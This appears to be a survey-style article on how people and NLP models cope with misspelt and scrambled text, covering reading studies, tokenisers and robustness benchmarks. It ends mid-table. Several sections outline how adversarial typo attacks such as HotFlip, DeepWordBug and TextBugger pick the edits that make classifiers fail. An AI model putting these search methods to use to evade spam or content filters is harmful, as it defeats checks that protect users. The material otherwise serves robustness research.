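| Inner orders | 1 | 2 | 6 | 24 | 720 | 40,320 | 3,628,800 |

The only possible change to a four-letter word is a swap of its two middle letters, and a random shuffle leaves them in place half the time. Shorter words never change, and they make up about 44% of the words in the British National Corpus, a large collection of British texts, according to Sperduti and Moreo (2025) in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*. A text in which a program has scrambled "every word" may therefore still contain nearly half of its words intact, including most function words, such as "the" and "of".

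### How well people read jumbled words

Research on scrambling the inner letters of words often cites a text that spread online in September 2003. It begins "Aoccdrnig to a rscheearch at Cmabrigde Uinervtisy" and claims that the order of a word's letters doesn't matter as long as the first and last are in the right place. Matt Davis, who worked on language at the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge, knew of no such research there.

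The idea goes back to Rawlinson's (1976) doctoral thesis at Nottingham, *The Significance of Letter Position in Word Recognition*. Some of its roughly 36 experiments shuffled the middle letters of words, while others replaced the same letters with *x*s. Comparing the two shows how much a letter helps when it is in the wrong place. Rawlinson concluded that readers identify middle letters largely independently of their position. In a 1999 letter to *New Scientist*, he recalled a fast reader who noticed only four or five errors on a page of muddled text, though errors can slow readers down even when they go unnoticed.

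Rayner, White and colleagues (2006), in *Raeding wrods with jubmled letetrs*, measured how much jumbled letters slow reading by tracking the eye movements of 30 students as they read 80 sentences.

| Position of the transposed letters | Example | Words per minute | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | problem | 255 | |
| Inside the word | probelm | 227 | 11% |
| End | problme | 189 | 26% |
| Beginning | rpoblem | 163 | 36% |

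The students answered questions about the sentences accurately, but half of them said they hadn't understood a few words. These figures probably understate how much the scrambles in the popular claim hinder reading, because only about 40% of the words contained a transposition and the published examples are all neighbour swaps, the mildest kind.

The Cambridge text is also easier than most scrambled text. Davis points out that 8 of the 15 words in one of its sentences are unchanged, that many of the others only have two neighbouring letters swapped, and that none of the jumbled words spells another word. He applied the same rule to a news report, and "the manslaughter of a teenage cancer patient" became "the magltheuansr of a tageene ceacnr pintaet", which is much harder to read. Readers can't recover the original of "The sprehas had ponits and patles" because it could be "The sherpas had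 pitons and plates" or "The shapers had points and pleats".

The text ends with the claim that people read each word as a whole. Larson, in *Rscheearch Shmecsearch*, argues that jumbled words are evidence against this. Moving tall letters and letters with tails changes a word's outline, yet people can still read the word.

People seem to need the right letters more than the right order. Rayner and colleagues cite a 1975 experiment in which replacing two inner letters with similar-looking ones (*pncblem*) doubled reading time, and replacing them with dissimilar ones (*prkylem*) tripled it. In a separate experiment, transposing inner letters lengthened reading time by only about 12%. The two experiments may have differed in other ways, but the gap is very large.

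Psychologists disagree about where this tolerance comes from. *Exploring the Character Transposition Effect and Locus in Chinese Word Recognition* (2026) contrasts theories that place it in early vision with theories that place it in word lookup. One lookup theory, the open-bigram model, holds that readers encode pairs of letters. If the letters in a pair need not be adjacent, *from* contains *fr*, *fo*, *fm*, *ro*, *rm* and *om*. *Form* has five of these six, with *or* in place of *ro*. *Friendly* and *freindly* share 27 of their 28 pairs. Under this encoding, a word with two adjacent letters swapped stays similar to the original but distinguishable from it, and the further a letter moves, the more pairs change.

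These findings come mostly from English. In *Cambridge University versus Hebrew University* (Velan and Frost, 2007), people who read both English and Hebrew saw sentences one word at a time, and transpositions did far more harm in Hebrew. *The flexibility of letter-position flexibility*, an eye-movement study, found large disruption for Hebrew words with a Semitic structure and much less for other Hebrew words, so the alphabet isn't the cause. Semitic words are built around roots, usually of three consonants, and different roots often contain the same consonants in a different order. Reordering letters may therefore make a Hebrew word's meaning unrecoverable when a similar change to an English word would not.

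### Two ways to ignore letter order

A developer can make a model immune to transpositions by representing each word in a way that doesn't depend on the order of its letters. The simplest method stores a vector for each letter and represents a word by the average of its letters' vectors, so *friendly*, *freindly* and *nlifyedr* all get the same vector.

*Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (Belinkov and Bisk, 2017) compared this method with an order-sensitive network that reads each word in overlapping runs of six letters. The table gives both models' BLEU scores for translation into English after training on clean text.

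| From | Order-sensitive, clean | One neighbour swap per word | Full scramble | Averaged letters, any order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 42.5 | 10.5 | 1.7 | 34.3 |
| German | 34.8 | 9.3 | 1.0 | 27.5 |
| Czech | 26.0 | 6.6 | 1.5 | 3.7 |

A single swap in each word of four or more letters looks mild to a person, but it caused most of the order-sensitive model's loss in performance. Inner scrambles were hardly worse, at 9.7 for French. For Czech, all three systems tested did slightly better on inner scrambles than on swaps, possibly because a random scramble sometimes leaves a short word unchanged.

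Averaging the letters lowered scores by seven to eight points on clean French and German text, and it made the Czech translations useless. Belinkov and Bisk suspect that the complex word forms of Czech caused this. Averaging also did not help with wrong letters. With one keyboard typo per word, the averaging model scored 4.3 on French, while the order-sensitive model scored 8.3.

Sakaguchi, Duh and colleagues (2016), in *Robsut Wrod Reocginiton via Semi-Character Recurrent Neural Network*, keep more information. Their network represents a word by three lists joined together:

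- the first letter;
- the number of times each letter occurs in between;
- the last letter.

For *friendly*, the first list marks *f*, the middle list counts one each of *r*, *i*, *e*, *n*, *d* and *l*, and the last list marks *y*. Scrambling the inner letters leaves all three lists unchanged. The network processes the sentence word by word, carries forward information from earlier words, and selects the correct spelling from a vocabulary of 10,000 words.

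The network corrected 98.96% of words with scrambled inner letters, while a common spelling checker corrected 57% and an order-sensitive network only 17%. Scrambling doesn't change the first network's input, so its score mainly shows how rarely two common words differ only in the order of their inner letters. Inserted letters do change the input, so that result is better evidence of robustness. The network corrected 96.7% of words with inserted letters, and the spelling checker corrected 88.5%. With deleted letters, the network corrected 85.7%.

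Sakaguchi and colleagues also trained versions that ignored more of the letter order. Accuracy was 98.7% when only the first letter had a fixed place, 98.1% when only the last did, and 96.8% when neither did. The first letter was therefore more useful than the last, as it was for Rayner's readers, although the differences were much smaller for the model.

### The price on anagrams

A representation that ignores the order of inner letters can't distinguish *form* from *from* or *there* from *three*. If it also ignores the positions of the first and last letters, it confuses *center* with *recent* and *creditors* with *directors*. Apart from mistakes with capitals, most of the semi-character network's errors come from such pairs.

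Sperduti and Moreo measured how common these collisions are. They sorted the inner letters of every word in the British National Corpus alphabetically, so that *friendly* and all its inner scrambles became *fdeilnry*. Only 0.12% of the roughly 1.1 million distinct word forms then matched another word, compared with 1.27% when they sorted all the letters.

These percentages understate the problem because some of the colliding words are very common. Colliding words occur about 2.5 million times in a corpus of roughly 100 million words, or about one word in 40. With all letters sorted, they occur about 36 million times, more than a third of the text.

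Context resolves most of these cases. Sperduti and Moreo hid each colliding word in an otherwise clean sentence and had BERT score the candidates. The right word scored highest 96.6% of the time when only the inner letters were sorted and 97.0% when all letters were sorted. At these rates, ignoring the order of the inner letters would cause about one error per 1,100 words, and ignoring all letter order would cause about one per 90. Context would be harder to use in a fully scrambled sentence.

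The accuracy figures also overstate the role of context, because always choosing *with* over the rare word *whit* would be right nearly every time, even without reading the sentence. BERT did much worse when neither word was much more common than the other. It chose correctly between *spectre* and *sceptre* in 39% of cases, which is below chance.

Sorting can also protect an ordinary model. If the developer sorts the inner letters of every word before tokenising the text, in training and in use, inner scrambles have no effect. Sperduti and Moreo trained three small BERT models from scratch to measure how much sorting lowers performance. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the average score was 0.712 with normal text, 0.675 with inner letters sorted and 0.694 with all letters sorted.

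Four times as much training raised the score for inner sorting to 0.709 but left the score for full sorting at 0.694. Sperduti and Moreo conclude that inner sorting mostly disguises information, while full sorting destroys some of it. But the model trained on normal text did not get the extra training, so inner sorting may lower the score by more than 0.003. Both sorted models also scored well below the normal-text model on judging whether sentences are grammatical, with 0.138 and 0.083 after the extra training, compared with 0.195.

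### How large language models read scrambled text

Large language models are not inherently robust to scrambling, and a scrambled word usually reaches them as a different series of tokens. But in *Unnatural Error Correction*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 could restore sentences such as "oJn amRh wno het 2023 Meatsrs ermtnoTuna" (Jon Rahm won the 2023 Masters Tournament). They took the sentences from recent news so that the models were unlikely to have memorised them.

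GPT-4's corrections removed more than 95% of the edit distance between the scrambled sentences and the originals, even when every letter could move. GPT-3.5-turbo removed 90% when the first and last letters of each word stayed in place, but only 73% when every letter could move. Open models of the time did far worse. When every letter could move and they had no worked examples, their output was no closer to the original than the scrambled sentence was.

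Restoring a sentence is an unusual task, so Cao and colleagues also had the models answer questions about scrambled text. Compared with a passage of random letters, a scrambled news passage improved GPT-4's answers 88% as much as a readable one did. On a set of maths problems, fully scrambling the questions lowered GPT-4's accuracy only from 67% to 64%, while GPT-3.5-turbo's fell from 53% to 30%. Keeping each word's first letter in place generally helped the models more than keeping its last, as it does for human readers.

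Smaller open models have since become fairly robust to the mildest transpositions. In the tests by Hu and colleagues described earlier, swapping neighbouring characters did about half as much harm as substituting characters.

In *Word Form Matters*, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied how three Llama models, with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters, internally recover a scrambled word. They chose words of at least ten letters that the tokeniser normally keeps whole, and shuffled some or all of the inner letters. For example, shuffling half of them turned *relationship* into *relatinioshp*. At each layer, they measured the cosine similarity between the model's vector for the last piece of the scrambled word and its vector for the clean word. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

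At the input, the two vectors were unrelated, even when the scramble was mild. Their similarity then rose from layer to layer. With a quarter of the inner letters shuffled, it almost reached 1 by the last layer, but with all of them shuffled it reached only about 0.5. In the largest model, the similarity for heavily scrambled words fell again in the later layers. Wang and colleagues suggest that this model starts to treat them as unrelated words.

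The repair seems to depend on particular attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Some heads consistently linked the last token of a scrambled word to its other tokens, and more of them became active as the scrambling increased.

Replacing all the surrounding words with underscores barely lowered the similarity, even for fully scrambled words. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models rely mainly on the form of the word, whereas people turn to context when the form isn't enough. But their test rarely required context, because words of ten or more letters rarely have anagrams and can usually be identified from their letters alone. Llama models also process text from left to right, so the vector for a scrambled word can't include information from anything after it. A model does need context to choose between *from* and *form*, which have the same letters.

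## How many edits, where, and who chooses them

Two developers can both test a model on deletions and get very different scores, because the term "deletion" doesn't specify how many letters to remove or how to choose them. One developer might remove a letter from every tenth word and the other every tenth letter. Either might pick the letters at random or search for the ones whose removal makes the model fail.

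### What "10% noise" can mean

If a program changes each character independently with probability *p*, it damages a word of *n* letters with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)*<sup>n</sup>*.

A program that edits each character with a probability of 5% damages 23% of five-letter words and 40% of ten-letter words. Setting the rate per character therefore damages more of the long words, which tend to carry the content. A program that instead makes one edit in 10% of the words changes 2% of the letters if words average five letters.

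The table shows what three readings of "10%" do to a text of 100 five-letter words.

| 10% of what? | Edits | Damaged words |
|---|---|---|
| All letters | about 50 | about 41 |
| Inner letters only | 30 | about 27 |
| Words, with one edit each | 10 | 10 |

A paper that reports the effect of 10% typos could mean 10% of characters or 10% of words, and the two can give very different scores. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023) present RobTest, a toolkit that measures typos in both units, in *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*. They tested RoBERTa on SST-2, a set of film review sentences to be labeled positive or negative, and it scored 95.3% on clean text. Random typos in 10% of characters lowered its score by 10.8 points, while one typo in each of 10% of words lowered it by only 1.9.

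Other programs make a fixed number of edits, which amounts to a higher rate in a short text. One misspelled word is 17% of a six-word review and 0.5% of a 200-word one. *Stability Analysis of ChatGPT-based Sentiment Analysis in AI Quality Assurance* (2024) allowed typos in one word per review and found that the predicted sentiment was easier to flip in short reviews. Setting a minimum number of edits can also raise the rate in short texts. *NLPerturbator* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024, a different group), which perturbs requests for computer code, multiplies a set rate by the number of places it may edit, but always makes at least one edit. With 20 such places and a rate of 2%, it makes one edit instead of 0.4, so the actual rate is 5%.

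Even after converting edit rates to the same unit, a developer who needs the score at another rate has to run the test again, because losses don't always grow in proportion to the rate. In the RobTest experiment, RoBERTa's average loss grew almost proportionally, from 5.2 points at 5% of characters to 10.8 at 10% and 21.8 at 20%. But when Moradi and Samwald raised the maximum from one edit per question to four, BERT's average loss on sorting questions by topic grew only from 15.8 points to 18.3.

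### Where the edits land

A random edit changes the first or last letter of a five-letter word 40% of the time, and of a ten-letter word 20% of the time. Many programs never change these letters. Leaving them unchanged makes the test easier for human readers, since the students in Rayner's experiment slowed down most when the transposed letters were at the beginning of a word.

Which word is edited can matter even more. In *Adv-BERT*, Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues (2020) put keyboard typos into film-review sentences and ranked the words by how strongly they influenced BERT's loss, which rises as the model gives the correct label less probability.

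| Typos | Most influential words | Random words | Least influential words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| 1 | 69.0% | 86.1% | 91.7% |
| 5 | 53.6% | 60.8% | 87.2% |
| 10 | 53.0% | 39.3% | 83.9% |

In the middle column, only the word is chosen at random. The program tries several typos in that word and keeps the most harmful one, which explains how accuracy could fall to 39.3%, below the roughly 50% that guessing would achieve.

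The first column stops falling after seven typos because the program keeps editing words that already have typos. Ten typos spread over random words did more harm than ten concentrated in a few important words.

The most harmful typos were also harder for people to notice. Ten people had three seconds per sentence to spot an error. With five typos in the least influential words, they noticed an error in about 41 of 100 sentences, compared with 19 when the typos were in the most influential words. Sun and colleagues suggest that a typo in a very common word, such as *ut* for *it*, is easy to notice.

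A word can also receive more than one edit by chance. When 5% of characters are edited, 10% of the damaged five-letter words and 21% of the damaged ten-letter words have two or more edits. These shares roughly double when 10% of characters are edited. A program can avoid multiple edits in a word by allowing only one per word.

Some edits cancel each other out. After one swap of neighbouring letters in *friendly*, a second random swap restores the word one time in seven. If the first and last letters must stay in place, a four-letter word has only one possible swap, so a second one always undoes the first. NLPerturbator avoids consecutive swaps within a word for this reason. A developer can also compare the output with the clean text and report how many edits remain.

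Texts at the same edit distance can contain different numbers of typos. *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) sets a limit of 30 edits per text and counts a swap as two. This allows 30 substitutions but only 15 swaps, and swaps did less harm than the other operations.

### One noisy copy or fresh noise

In noise-augmented training, a program can perturb the training texts once and reuse the result, or perturb them again in every pass. If it reuses the same copy for ten passes, the model trains on the same misspelling of *friendly* ten times, which makes it easier to memorise that particular misspelling. If the program instead picks one of the word's 441 possible single edits at random in each pass, with equal probability, the model will usually train on ten different misspellings.

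Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) made a similar comparison in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*. They trained BERT further on either one set of randomly misspelt reviews or misspellings that fooled the current model, adding new ones as the model changed. Under an attack with one edit per review, the first model classified 41.0% of reviews correctly and the second 47.0%, compared with 45.8% for a model with neither kind of extra training. The second method both chose edits differently and renewed them more often, so the gap can't be attributed to fresh noise alone.

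For a random test, a fixed copy is better, because it gives every model the same errors.

### When the old label no longer fits

If a test asks for the price of a soup and a swap changes $10.74 on the menu to $1.074, a model that reads the menu correctly will be marked wrong, because the stored answer is still $10.74. Training on the same example would teach the model to move decimal points.

Changing *there* to *three* can have the same effect, because it turns "There are vegetarian dishes" into "Three are vegetarian dishes", which adds a number. The edit doesn't affect a sentiment label, but it changes the correct answer to "How many dishes are vegetarian?", so a developer has to check labels separately for each task.

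Most texts keep their correct label when the edit rate is low. Moradi and Samwald showed 20 people texts with one to three edits, mostly to characters, and 94% of the texts were still understandable and kept their meaning. Pruthi and colleagues checked 50 edited reviews that had fooled a model, and 48 kept their sentiment, compared with 49 of 50 unedited reviews.

At higher rates, the unit matters again. Chen and colleagues (RobTest) had three people judge 50 texts per setting that had fooled a model. The table shows the share that kept both their label and the meaning relevant to it.

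| Rate | Typos by characters | Typos by words, one edit each |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94% | 100% |
| 30% | 26% | 100% |
| 50% | 6% | 82% |

When a program changes 30% of the characters, most of the model's supposed mistakes are on texts that people can't reliably interpret either, so a low score at that rate is poor evidence of a weakness in the model.

### What the usual protections leave out

Like the safeguards on deletions described earlier, each of these protections narrows the test.

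| Protection | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|
| Keep the first and last letters | slips at either end of a word, such as a missing plural *s* |
| Skip short words | *no*, *not* and most other function words |
| Skip stop words (very common words) | function words of any length |
| Edit only lower-case letters | numbers, abbreviations and the first letters of names |
| Reject edits that produce a known word | *form* for *from* |
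| Require a high similarity score | readable typos that confuse the program measuring similarity |

Pruthi and colleagues combine the first three and edit only words of at least four letters. NLPerturbator uses the fourth, and *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2018) uses the fifth.

The last protection, from *TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018), is to convert the original and edited texts into vectors with a separate language model and require a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. But that model may also misread typos. RobTest compared similarity scores with human judgements and found that the scores didn't reliably identify invalid texts, and that the perturbation rate was a better indicator.

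### How an attack finds harmful edits

HotFlip estimates the effect of every possible single-letter substitution from one forward and one backward run of the model. An attacker could instead run the model on each substitution, but the word *friendly* alone has 200.

It represents each character as a list with one entry for every symbol in the alphabet. The entry for the character in the text is 1, and the others are 0. The backward run computes the gradient, which shows how fast the loss would rise if each entry increased. Replacing *a* with *b* lowers one entry from 1 to 0 and raises another from 0 to 1, so the estimated change in the loss is

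gradient for *b* − gradient for *a*.

Suppose the gradient at the fifth position of *friendly* is 0.2 for *n*, 0.9 for *m* and −0.1 for *x*. Changing *n* to *m* should then raise the loss by 0.7, while changing *n* to *x* should lower it by 0.3. HotFlip compares these estimates across all positions and picks the change with the highest one.

HotFlip treats an insertion as a chain of substitutions. To turn *friendly* into *friendlly*, it replaces the *y* with an *l* and the blank after it with a *y*. Inserting an *x* at the front takes nine substitutions, because every letter shifts one place to the right. A deletion is also a chain of substitutions, but the letters shift to the left. HotFlip adds up the estimates for a chain of *N* substitutions and divides the total by √(2*N*), so that a chain doesn't score higher just because it is longer. The nine-step insertion needs three times the total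 of a single substitution to get the same score.

HotFlip combines several edits by keeping the ten most promising partial combinations at each step and extending them. Ebrahimi and colleagues tested it on a character-level news-topic classifier, allowing it to change up to 10% of the characters in a text. The classifier mislabeled more than 90% of the texts, even when an attack counted as successful only if the classifier's confidence in the wrong label reached 90%. With a threshold of 50%, HotFlip changed only 4.18% of the characters on average.

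The gradient is accurate only for tiny changes, and replacing a letter is a larger one, so the ranking can be wrong. HotFlip could therefore miss the typo in "choose tour reaction" described earlier.

HotFlip needs access to the model's internals, while Gao and colleagues' DeepWordBug attack needs only the model's output scores. One version of DeepWordBug replaces each word in turn with the entry for unknown words. If replacing *friendly* lowers the score for "positive" from 0.96 to 0.58, and replacing *the* lowers it only to 0.95, *friendly* is the better target. Other versions add words one at a time, starting from the beginning or the end of the text, and measure how much each word changes the score. The attack then makes a random edit in each of the highest-ranked words until it reaches its edit limit.

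TextBugger also chooses the edit. When it can only see the model's scores, it works as follows:

1. Classify each sentence separately, and start with the one that most strongly supports the current label.
2. Delete each word of that sentence in turn to find the most important ones.
3. For the top word, try an added space, a deletion, a swap, a substituted character and a word of similar meaning.
4. Keep the version that lowers the score most, and move on to the next word until the label changes.

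On film reviews, TextBugger fooled Microsoft's sentiment service every time while changing 5.7% of the words. DeepWordBug changed 10% and succeeded 56.3% of the time. Li and colleagues attribute TextBugger's better results to its choice of the best edit, but its use of synonyms may also have helped.

Pruthi and colleagues try every allowed edit, without ranking the words first, until one changes the label. For a second edit, they keep the most damaging first edit and try every allowed edit on the remaining words. This search is exhaustive for one edit but can miss harmful pairs of edits.

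### Random and chosen edits at the same budget

In the cleanest comparison, the RobTest group made at least 100 edited copies of each review, changing 10% of the characters either at random or in the words that mattered most to the model. The table gives RoBERTa's accuracy averaged over all copies, and the share of reviews for which the model got every copy right.

| Where the edits go | Average accuracy | Every copy right |
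|---|---|---|
| Random places | 84.5% | 13.5% |
| Important words | 60.0% | 45.0% |

Targeting important words lowered average accuracy by a further 24.5 points. But random edits caused at least one failure in more reviews, probably because the targeted edits kept varying the same few words. An attacker who knows nothing about the model can therefore do well by trying many random versions, say 100, and sending the one that works, though edits selected this way are no longer random.

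Gao and colleagues found a much larger gap. With up to 30 edits, the accuracy of a news classifier with a word list fell from 90.5% to 89.3% when the words were chosen at random and to 24.8% when they were chosen by DeepWordBug's ranking. The 1.2-point drop from random edits is hard to explain, because the average news item has only 41 words and 30 edits would damage about three quarters of them. On spam, where 30 edits affect about 16% of the words, random edits lowered accuracy from 96.4% to 67.8% and ranked ones to 48.1%. The finding that ranked edits do more harm than random ones is more trustworthy than the size of the difference.

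How edits are selected can also change which family of edits looks most damaging. The table shows BERT's accuracy on film reviews after the attack by Pruthi and colleagues. Its accuracy on the unedited reviews is 90.3%. The last column is the number of edits that their rules allow in the word *friendly*.

| Edit | One chosen edit | Two chosen edits | Options in *friendly* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour swap | 64.1% | 47.4% | 5 |
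| Deletion | 59.2% | 39.9% | 6 |
| Neighbouring key | 54.3% | 34.9% | about 25 |
| Insertion | 46.2% | 26.4% | 176 |

In Moradi and Samwald's random tests, insertions did slightly less harm than deletions. When an attacker chose the edits in Pruthi and colleagues' tests, insertions did the most harm, which they explain by the larger number of versions the attacker can try. Sun and colleagues also selected their edits but found insertions the least harmful. Their program had fewer options because it only inserted characters that fit a keyboard slip. We therefore can't use a random test's ranking of edit types to predict which type will be most useful to an attacker.

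### What a score can support

The average from a random test describes typical errors and puts no limit on what an attacker can do.

Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Encodings*, define robust accuracy as the share of texts that a model classifies correctly in every allowed version. An attack can only overestimate it, because the search may miss a version that fails. A certificate, like those of Abad Rocamora and colleagues, can only underestimate it:

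certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

Robust accuracy is rarely practical to measure directly. "The service was friendly and quick" has 1,658 versions with one misspelt word. Jones and colleagues allow one edit in every word, which makes about 300 trillion versions possible. To reduce this number, they assign the same code to many words that share a possible typo (*at* and *aunt* can both become *aut*). All the misspellings of a sentence then produce only a few coded versions, and the model can classify every one. Averaged over six tasks, BERT with these codes had a robust accuracy of 71.3%. BERT with a typo corrector scored 35.3% under an attack, and BERT trained on random typos scored 12.2%. The last two figures are upper limits, so the codes' advantage over the corrector is at least 36 points.

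A failed attack is much weaker evidence than a successful one. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) applied a few predefined edits to text messages, and a spam filter's confidence barely changed in the examples shown. A search might have found an edit that worked.

Attack results also come in two easily confused forms, the attack's success rate and the model's accuracy under attack. In an example from TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a model classified 157 of 200 reviews correctly, and the DeepWordBug attack made it misclassify 128 of those. The success rate is 128 out of 157, or 81.5%, because it leaves out the reviews the model got wrong before the attack. The accuracy under attack is 29 out of 200, or 14.5%.

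A report of a test with misspelt text should state:

- the unit of the perturbation rate, any minimum or maximum, and the rate actually reached;
- how the program draws the family, the word, the position and any new character;
- whether several edits may fall on one word or cancel out;
- which words, letters and numbers are protected;
- whether the edits are random or chosen, with the number of copies per text or the search method, its access to the model and the number of tries;
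- how many edited texts people checked, and how many kept their label;
- clean accuracy, accuracy on the edited text, and a separate score for each family.

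## Why one changed character can mislead a model

Most large language models cut text into tokens by byte-pair encoding. To build such a tokeniser, a developer starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often in a large body of text. Each merge becomes a rule, and the tokeniser later applies the rules to new text in the same order. Suppose a very small tokeniser has five rules:

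1. *o* + *r* → *or*
2. *d* + *o* → *do*
3. *t* + *or* → *tor*
4. *c* + *tor* → *ctor*
5. *do* + *ctor* → *doctor*

These rules assemble *doctor* into a single token. The table shows what they make of one misspelling from each family.

| Edit | Misspelling | Tokens | Token edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | docor | do + c + or | 3 |
| Insertion | docttor | do + c + t + tor | 4 |
| Substitution | dovtor | do + v + tor | 3 |
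| Neighbour swap | doctro | do + c + t + r + o | 5 |

The last column gives the edit distance counted in whole tokens. For example, turning *doctor* into *do* + *c* + *or* takes one substitution and two insertions. The swap has the largest effect here because the last three rules depend on *or*, which never forms. With different rules, another edit might have a larger effect.

Real tokenisers have tens of thousands of rules, so they usually leave longer pieces. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) lists how several of them split *doctro*. GPT-4o's tokeniser produces *doct* + *ro*, and Llama 3.2's produces *do* + *ct* + *ro*. The model has a vector for each piece, but it learned that vector from all the other words in which the piece occurs, and few words that contain *ro* have anything to do with doctors.

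A misspelling can leave the familiar token in place. Two of the tokenisers split *capitall* into *capital* + *l*, but most split it into *capit* + *all*, which adds a misleading real word. Other misspellings cause errors even though the word remains a single token. When Altıntaş and colleagues changed *week* to *weak* in "The number of days in a week is", 6 of 14 models no longer chose the right answer.

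### One wrong letter against one missing word

Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, measured this breakage on five types of tokeniser. Replacing one character changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, while deleting a whole word changed 1.0 to 1.7. By this count, a wrong letter changes two or three times as many tokens as a missing word. The paper also gives a ratio between 6 and 10 at a noise rate of 10%, but that compares a tenth of the characters with a tenth of the words, so the character noise makes several times as many edits.

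The main question of the study is whether different models react to noise in the same way. Tao and colleagues tested nine sentence-embedding models, which turn a sentence into a vector so that sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors. They scored each model by how well its similarities matched human ratings, then added noise and recorded the share of the clean score that the model kept. At each noise level, they calculated

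disagreement = standard deviation of the nine shares ÷ mean of the nine shares

and averaged the results over all levels. If the models keep 60% of their scores on average, with a standard deviation of 6 points, the disagreement is 10%.

| Noise | Disagreement between models |
|---|---|
| Swapped words | 1.0% |
| Deleted words | 2.2% |
| Synonyms | 3.3% |
| Scanning errors | 10.2% |
| Neighbouring keys | 11.4% |
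| Random substitutions | 14.2% |
| Deleted characters | 19.1% |
| Neighbour swaps | 19.4% |

(For neighbour swaps, the paper also gives 20.1%. It has no figure for insertions.)

These figures measure how far a result for one model carries over to another, not how much harm each edit does. An edit that halved every model's score would have a disagreement of zero. A developer who knows how missing words affect one of these models can predict their effect on the others quite well, but has to test each model separately on misspellings.

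Heavier damage alone can't explain the difference. With 30% of words deleted, the nine models kept between 63% and 65% of their scores. With 10% of characters replaced, they kept between 51% and 63%. The average losses are similar, but the range is 2 points for word deletion and 12 for character replacement.

### Is the tokeniser to blame?

Tao and colleagues attribute the disagreement to tokenisers, which split the same misspelt word in different ways. Deleting a whole word causes few such differences, because it only removes that word's tokens, whichever tokeniser is used.

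If they are right, models with the same tokeniser should agree more. For random substitutions, disagreement does fall, from 14.2% across all nine models to 8.6% among those with BERT's tokeniser and 5.6% in a group built around MiniLM, a compact language model. But models that share a tokeniser often also share a design and a training method, either of which could make them behave alike.

Another test grouped the wrong characters into runs to vary how many tokens they broke, while keeping the models and the share of damaged characters fixed. Twelve wrong letters scattered over a text can break twelve words, whereas a run of twelve falls on two or three. As the runs grew from 1 character to 12, token edits per token fell from 0.73 to 0.36 and disagreement from 14.3% to 5.6%. This fits the argument, but a run of twelve wrong characters also wipes out whole words, so the noise becomes more like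 word deletion in every respect, not just in the number of tokens it changes.

The most direct evidence comes from CANINE, a model that reads single characters and so has no larger tokens for a changed character to break. Tao and colleagues gave CANINE and three subword models the same additional training. With 10% of characters replaced, CANINE kept 70% of its score on clean text, while the subword models kept 49% to 55%. All four kept 85% to 90% when words were missing, so CANINE wasn't more robust in general. However, the comparison includes only one character-level model, and its original training differed from that of the others.

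Two edits that change the same number of tokens can mislead a model to different degrees. When Tao and colleagues compared such edits, a word edit moved the sentence's vector about three times as far as a character edit. Deleting a word removes its meaning, whereas the tokens *do* + *ct* + *ro* still contain clues to *doctor*. Token counts are therefore more useful for explaining why models respond differently to misspellings than for predicting the harm from a particular one.

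The effect is also weaker in large language models. Tao and colleagues measured how much noise shifted the next-token probabilities of 18 models with up to 72 billion parameters. Disagreement was 2.0% for deleted words, 4.8% for random substitutions, 4.9% for neighbour swaps and 5.5% for neighbouring keys. When the results were scaled differently, the figures for deleted words and random substitutions were much closer, at 5.7% and 7.0%.

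### Fourteen models that differ in their tokenisers

To isolate the effect of the tokeniser, Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 language models that differed only in their tokenisers. Each had about one billion parameters, and all shared the same architecture, starting values and sources of text. The researchers then tested the models on easy multiple-choice questions, such as what the capital of France is, and on misspelt versions prepared by native speakers.

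The table shows the accuracy lost on English questions as a share of clean accuracy. ByT5's tokeniser splits text into single bytes. TokenMonster looks ahead in the text before choosing a split, and limits how many ways the same word can appear.

| Tokeniser | Vocabulary | Clean accuracy | Neighbouring keys | Deleted characters | Typos such as *doctro* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByT5 | 259 | 90% | 19% | 9% | 17% |
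| TokenMonster | 32,000 | 88% | 22% | 4% | 8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 128,256 | 100% | 12% | 17% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 200,000 | 93% | 13% | 18% | 24% |
| Average of all 14 | | 95% | 18% | 13% | 15% |

The tokeniser clearly makes a difference, but no tokeniser in the table is best on every kind of change. TokenMonster's does very well on deletions but worse than average on keyboard slips. The individual figures are also rough, because the English part of the benchmark has 1,180 questions across 42 kinds of change. That is about 28 questions for each kind, so one question changes a score by around 4 points.

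Across all kinds of change and all five languages in the benchmark, TokenMonster's model lost the least accuracy, at 17% compared with an average of 24%. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that the tokeniser's consistency helps. It treats *hello* the same with or without a space in front, while many tokenisers have a separate token for each. However, the model also had the lowest accuracy of the 14 on unchanged text, at 76% compared with an average of 84%.

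Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that the tokeniser matters more for robustness than the size of the model. Typing and scanning errors are a partial exception. With Llama 3.2's tokeniser, the performance loss from these errors in English fell from 20% to 15% to 9% as the model grew from 300 million to 1 billion to 7 billion parameters. The average loss over all kinds of change fell only from 26% to 22%.

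### What typos cost on reasoning tasks

In the main experiment of *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered 1,000 questions from each of four question sets. A program changed one character, or swapped two neighbouring characters, in a given share of the words. The table shows the models' average accuracy on school maths problems, yes/no questions about a passage, and all four sets together.

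| Words changed | Maths: keyboard | Maths: swap | Yes/no: keyboard | Yes/no: swap | All four: keyboard | All four: swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 69% | 86% | 86% | 74% | 74% |
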